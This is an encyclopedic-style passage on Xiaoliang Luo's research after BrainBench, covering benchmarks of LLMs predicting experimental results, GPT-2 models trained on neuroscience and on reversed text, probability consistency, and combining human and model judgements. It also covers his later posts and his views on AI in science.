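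The most basic objection is that a researcher planning an experiment doesn't have two candidate results, one of which is sure to be true. Luo and colleagues present the two-way choice as a first step. They expect later systems to generate a set of possible results and judge how likely each one is. Later benchmarks have begun to test whether success at the first task carries over to the second.

### Newer models and related tests

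The 15 models are now several generations old, and their scores reflect what LLMs could do in 2023. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) used BrainBench again, but with small GPT-2 models. The evidence on newer systems comes from similar tasks.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, kept the two-way choice but asked which of two real ideas from AI papers had performed better. Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right on 52 per cent of pairs. An answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding relevant papers, the score rose to 77 per cent. On 45 pairs about language processing, a much smaller sample than BrainBench's, the system got 29 right and the majority vote of five experts got 22. The system also scored 63.6 per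 cent on a set of unpublished projects, where memorisation was impossible. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that even models with 8 billion parameters can beat frontier models at this kind of comparison after training on past results.

The 2023 models reached 81 per cent on BrainBench without such training. Neuroscience results may be easier to predict than which AI method will perform best, or it may be easier to recognise a real abstract beside an edited copy than to choose between two real ideas. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

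Accuracy drops when the model has to produce the answer itself. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers that appeared after March 2025. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally did best on multiple choice, worse on free answers and worst on numerical answers. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 14 to 26 per cent, and the experts' was about 20 per cent. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 to 80 per cent as they judged an outcome more predictable, but the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however confident they were. This seems to contradict BrainBench's finding on calibration, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, partly because many commercial models don't provide token probabilities,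 whereas Luo's group calculated it from perplexity.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a similar split using 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach out of four in 79 per cent of cases. When it had to propose an approach, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what had worked. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 per cent of the time, less than the 57 per cent it would have scored by always answering "no". But GPT-5.4 did barely better on advances from before its training cutoff, which it could have learned about, so the yes-or-no score may reflect how the questions work as much as poor forecasting.

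Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that two-way choices also hide the size of an effect. They asked five models to predict how much each of 269 changes would help or harm a machine-learning system. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, but its predictions shared only about half their variance with the real outcomes (R² = 0.49). The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 76 per cent and 0.38. All five models underestimated large effects. When the true effect was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2.

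*NIBench* (2026) is closer to Luo's field. It compares Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with older models on three neuroimaging questions. For each question, the models judge whether specific claims hold. As a control, each model also answers without access to the data, to show how well it does from prior knowledge alone. That control resembles the BrainBench task but is far smaller, with three questions and three runs of each.

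## Follow-up studies, the Foresight Institute and his views on AI in science, 2024 to 2026

The BrainBench study did not explain why the models did so well. They might have used general reasoning abilities that emerge from training on trillions of tokens, or learned statistical patterns in the neuroscience literature. In May 2024 Luo, Guangzhi Sun and Love tested the second possibility with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the smallest models in the original study.

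### A small model trained only on neuroscience

*Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* compares several versions of this model on BrainBench's 200 expert-written items. One version kept GPT-2's original training on web pages and was trained further on the neuroscience text the group had collected for BrainGPT. It scored 63.5 per cent. Others started from random weights and learned only from the neuroscience text, and the best of these scored 63 per cent, which is one fewer correct answer. The human experts averaged 63.4 per cent.

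The result for training from scratch depended on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-2's method starts with very small units and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours until it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A tokenizer built from web pages will have single tokens for everyday words, but it may cut a term such as "dopaminergic" into several pieces. With GPT-2's original tokenizer, the model trained from scratch performed worse than the experts. It matched them when the researchers built a new tokenizer of the same size from neuroscience papers. The two vocabularies shared only 47.9 per cent of their tokens. GPT-4 classed 25.4 per cent of the new tokens as typical of neuroscience, compared with 12.0 per cent of the old ones.

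Luo, Sun and Love think keeping technical terms whole helps the model use limited training text better. It also fits more of a paper into the 1,024 tokens the model can process at once. They did not test these explanations separately.

So a model doesn't need broad training to match the experts' average. But 63 per cent is 18 points below the large models' average, so this result doesn't explain their lead over the experts. Two bigger versions of GPT-2, with 355 million and 774 million parameters, help explain it. They did progressively better after training from scratch on the same text, and the largest beat the experts. Size is not the only factor, since TinyLlama, a general model with 1.1 billion parameters, lagged behind.

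Confidence, measured by perplexity gaps, was also only weakly linked to accuracy in the smallest model, but the link was clear in both larger versions. The reported p-value of 0.049 for the smallest model appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10.

Training a model from scratch also guards against leaked answers, which can inflate accuracy. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, unrestricted web search raised accuracy on yes-or-no forecasting questions from 54 to 78 per cent. When the search excluded material from after the cutoff date, accuracy rose only to 56 per cent, which was not a significant change.

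### Training on backward text

Some researchers treat LLMs as models of how people process language, partly because they can predict brain activity and behaviour during language tasks. In November 2024, Luo, Love and Michael Ramscar of the University of Tübingen challenged this view by training models on text that no person could learn a language from. They reversed the neuroscience papers letter by letter, so that "apple" would become "elppa". They then built a tokenizer from the reversed text and trained GPT-2 on it in three sizes, alongside three models trained on normal text. They tested the backward models on a version of BrainBench with its abstracts also reversed.

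In both directions, the 124-million-parameter model matched the experts and the 774-million-parameter model beat them. The backward models scored slightly higher overall, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.24). The paper's title says that LLMs "perform equivalently" on the two kinds of text, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish equivalence. With only three models in each direction, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

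The researchers conclude that success on a language task isn't evidence that a model learns as people do. Human language developed for listeners who hear words in order and in real time. If a transformer does equally well without that order, its success with normal text doesn't show that it learns like a human. They describe LLMs as general pattern learners, which fits the success of transformers in weather prediction and protein design. They also reject the idea that LLMs are mere "stochastic parrots", because finding such patterns takes sophisticated learning.

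This is a good argument against reading too much into BrainBench scores, but it is weaker evidence about language. BrainBench mainly tests knowledge of neuroscience, and reversing a text doesn't change which terms occur together. A test of grammar might be more sensitive to direction. Reversed text is also less strange to a model than to a human reader, because the model processes the code numbers of its tokens rather than letters.

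Two other measures did depend on direction. The backward models had higher perplexity, and the items that were difficult for them had less in common with the ones that were difficult for the experts. Luo's next paper reported errors in how the group had made both comparisons.

### Why reading order should not change perplexity

*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, which Luo, Ramscar and Love published with Xinyi Xu in May 2025, starts with a proof. A model calculates the probability of a text one token at a time, but the chain rule of probability gives the same total whichever token comes first. For a text of two words, a and b:

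P(a, b) = P(a) · P(b | a) = P(b) · P(a | b)

Take the text "neurons fire", with invented figures. Suppose that 20 per cent of two-word texts begin with "neurons", and that half of those end with "fire". The probability of the whole text is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Now go backward. If 25 per cent of texts end with "fire" and 40 per cent of those begin with "neurons", the probability is 0.25 × 0.4, which is again 0.1. Perplexity is 1/√0.1, or about 3.16, in both directions. For n tokens, the perplexity formula used for BrainBench reduces to

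PPL = exp(−(1/n) · log P(x₁, …, xₙ))

The formula uses only the probability of the whole text, so the order of calculation makes no difference.

In practice, a model such as GPT-2 needs something before the first token to predict it, so researchers can add a special token that marks the beginning. Without this marker, the model doesn't score the first token. In the example, a forward model would then score only "fire" after "neurons", with a probability of 0.5 and a perplexity of 2. A backward model would score only "neurons" before "fire", with a probability of 0.4 and a perplexity of 2.5. The perplexities differ because the models have scored different tokens, though the difference could be mistaken for an effect of direction.

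The 2024 backward-text study left out the marker, as did studies by two other groups. It also used a separate tokenizer for the reversed text, so the forward and backward models divided the same papers into different tokens. Only other groups made a third kind of error, which was to compare multiplication in the form "p × q = m" with "m = p × q". This reverses the problem but does not exactly reverse the tokens.

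Luo and his co-authors then trained 27 new GPT-2 models, covering three sizes, three token orders and three random starting points. All used the same tokenizer and passages, with the marker in place. For the third order, they shuffled the tokens of every passage in the same way.

On 9,413 passages kept out of training, the perplexities of forward and backward models correlated at 0.995. The forward models still had slightly lower perplexity, and the gap grew from 0.19 standard deviations in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. The shuffled models were worse by more than two standard deviations. These gaps don't contradict the proof, because it applies to a single consistent set of probabilities and each network only approximates the true ones. GPT-2 evidently learns some orders better than others.

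The paper attributes the perplexity gaps to self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights the influence of each earlier token on the current one. In the forward and backward models, attention was biased towards both neighbouring tokens and the most distant ones, while in the shuffled models it generally declined with distance. The researchers measured these biases but did not change them to see whether the gaps would shrink, so the causal claim is still a hypothesis.

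The new models confirm most of the backward-text study but not all of it:

| Measure | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| BrainBench accuracy, forward against backward | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perplexity on held-out text | Higher for backward models | Higher for backward models |
| Correlation with experts on item difficulty, forward models | 0.13 | 0.12 |
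| Correlation with experts on item difficulty, backward models | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The 2024 study took the difference between 0.13 and 0.05 as a sign that backward models are less aligned with human judgement. The difference between 0.12 and 0.10 is not significant (p = 0.34), and the 2025 paper withdraws the claim. The main conclusion, that models can reach expert level on backward text, still holds. The 2025 study reversed the order of tokens but not the letters within them, so it does not exactly repeat the earlier experiment.

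### Combining human and model judgements

The low agreement between models and experts could be useful, because when a person and a model make different mistakes, each can correct the other's. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person can still improve a team when the model is better on average. Felipe Yáñez led the study, and Luo contributed to the method and the analysis.

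The team's decision comes from logistic regression, a standard way to turn evidence into a probability:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_H · x_H + β_M · x_M)))

Here x_H is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. The model's vote, x_M, is defined the same way, using the perplexity gap as its confidence. The weights β_H and β_M reflect how accurate the person and the model are and how well each one's confidence tracks its accuracy. The researchers fit these weights to past answers.

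Suppose that β₀ is 0, β_H is 1 and β_M is 2. A person chooses the first option with a confidence of 0.9, and the model chooses the second with a confidence of 0.2. The sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which gives the first option a probability of 62 per cent, so the joint decision is the person's choice. If the model's confidence is 0.8 instead, the sum is −0.7 and the probability falls to 33 per cent, so the joint decision is the model's choice. Adding another member requires only one more term in the sum.

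For the neuroscience test, Yáñez and colleagues used the 100 BrainBench items that GPT-4 had written, 503 human answers to them, and three chat versions of Llama 2. They tried all 15 possible teams of a human and the three models, from each member alone to all four together. To test a team on an item, they fitted the weights without using any answers to that item.

Adding a person improved every team of models, and a person with one model did better than two models. The paper plots each team's accuracy but reports only a significance test for the gain, not its size in percentage points. The test probably overstates the significance, because it treats the teams as independent although they share members and answers.

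When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the direction of each vote, teams with a person no longer had a reliable advantage. So on BrainBench the benefit depended on calibration. In a second task, with blurred and distorted photographs, adding a person also helped, but using confidence made no difference to those teams. The image classifiers almost always gave high probabilities, so their confidence carried little information.

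The researchers chose items and models for which people and machines performed similarly. They acknowledge that the benefit may shrink as LLMs improve, since a model that is never wrong would gain nothing from a human partner. They also combined the human and model answers only statistically. Nobody saw a model's answer and then reconsidered their own, so the study doesn't show how well scientists would work with such a system.

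### Luo's posts after UCL

The backward-text paper of November 2024 still lists Luo at UCL. An undated page on Technology Networks, a science news site, lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow at the Foresight Institute, working with open-source communities on ways for LLMs to speed up discovery. Smith's interview with him for the same site, *How AI Tools Are Shaping the Future of Neuroscience*, also places him there. Luo mentions the backward-text paper as recent, so the interview probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025.

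The evidence for the post comes from Technology Networks, not Foresight. Foresight did give Love an AI safety grant, which both 2025 papers acknowledge. The work would interest the institute because, according to its *Request for Proposals*, it funds open-source research assistants and forecasting systems, and its past projects include one that used LLMs to score whether findings are likely to replicate.

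Love moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory in March 2025. By May, the paper on probability consistency listed Luo at EmpiriQal Inc. The Transmitter's *How neuroscientists are using AI* also links him to EmpiriQal and names him and Love as leaders of the BrainGPT project. Love says in the article that the team is working with AE Studio on open-source tools to predict study outcomes and estimate whether past results would replicate.

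Love cites a possible biomarker for Parkinson's disease as an example of what such tools could do. Michael Schwarzschild, of Harvard Medical School, discovered it and only later learned that studies from the 1980s and 1990s had hinted at it. The BrainGPT project's models picked the correct result as the most likely. This single case shows that models can use neglected evidence, but not that they can predict a finding without precedent.

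His most recent listing, in the 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, is as an independent researcher, so it is unclear whether he still has a role at EmpiriQal.

### Luo's views on AI in science

In the interview with Smith, Luo describes two main uses of AI in neuroscience, which match the two halves of his career. Neural networks can model the mechanisms behind brain activity, as in his work on attention and concept learning. LLMs can help scientists digest the literature, notice neglected problems and find new directions, which is the hope behind BrainBench. He thinks engineering has driven most recent progress in AI. Ideas from the brain could still make AI systems easier to interpret and more robust, but he considers this only one of several worthwhile approaches.

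Luo calls direct experimental evidence "irreplaceable". Scientists can't test every hypothesis, so he wants to use models to help identify the most promising experiments. BrainGPT was wrong 14 per cent of the time when choosing between only two options, which supports his caution.

When asked whether LLMs process information as brains do, Luo cites the backward-text study and calls LLMs "more general pattern-learning machines than human brains". The study is better evidence that LLMs are general pattern learners than that they are more general than brains, since it didn't test how well people can learn from reversed text. He also expects the BrainBench approach to be especially valuable in biology, where discoveries often draw on several fields, but none of the four follow-up studies tested it outside neuroscience.

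On ethics, he says that AI should "augment rather than override human expertise", because its training data contain biases. Scientists have to know when to accept a prediction and when to challenge it. The work on teams supports keeping people involved, but not giving them the final decision. If an average BrainBench expert and an average model made their errors independently, the model would be right in about 72 per cent of their disagreements, so an expert who always overruled it would do worse than one who always deferred. The regression instead follows whichever side has the stronger evidence, which sometimes means overruling the person.

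Luo takes no position on AI risk, alignment or regulation in the interview or in the four papers. He comes closest in the 2025 paper on probability consistency, where he and his co-authors suspect that inconsistent probabilities contribute to LLMs' hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) and propose measuring the inconsistency as a warning sign. They haven't tested this. Measuring it would be expensive for a large LLM, because it requires a second model trained on the same text in a different order.
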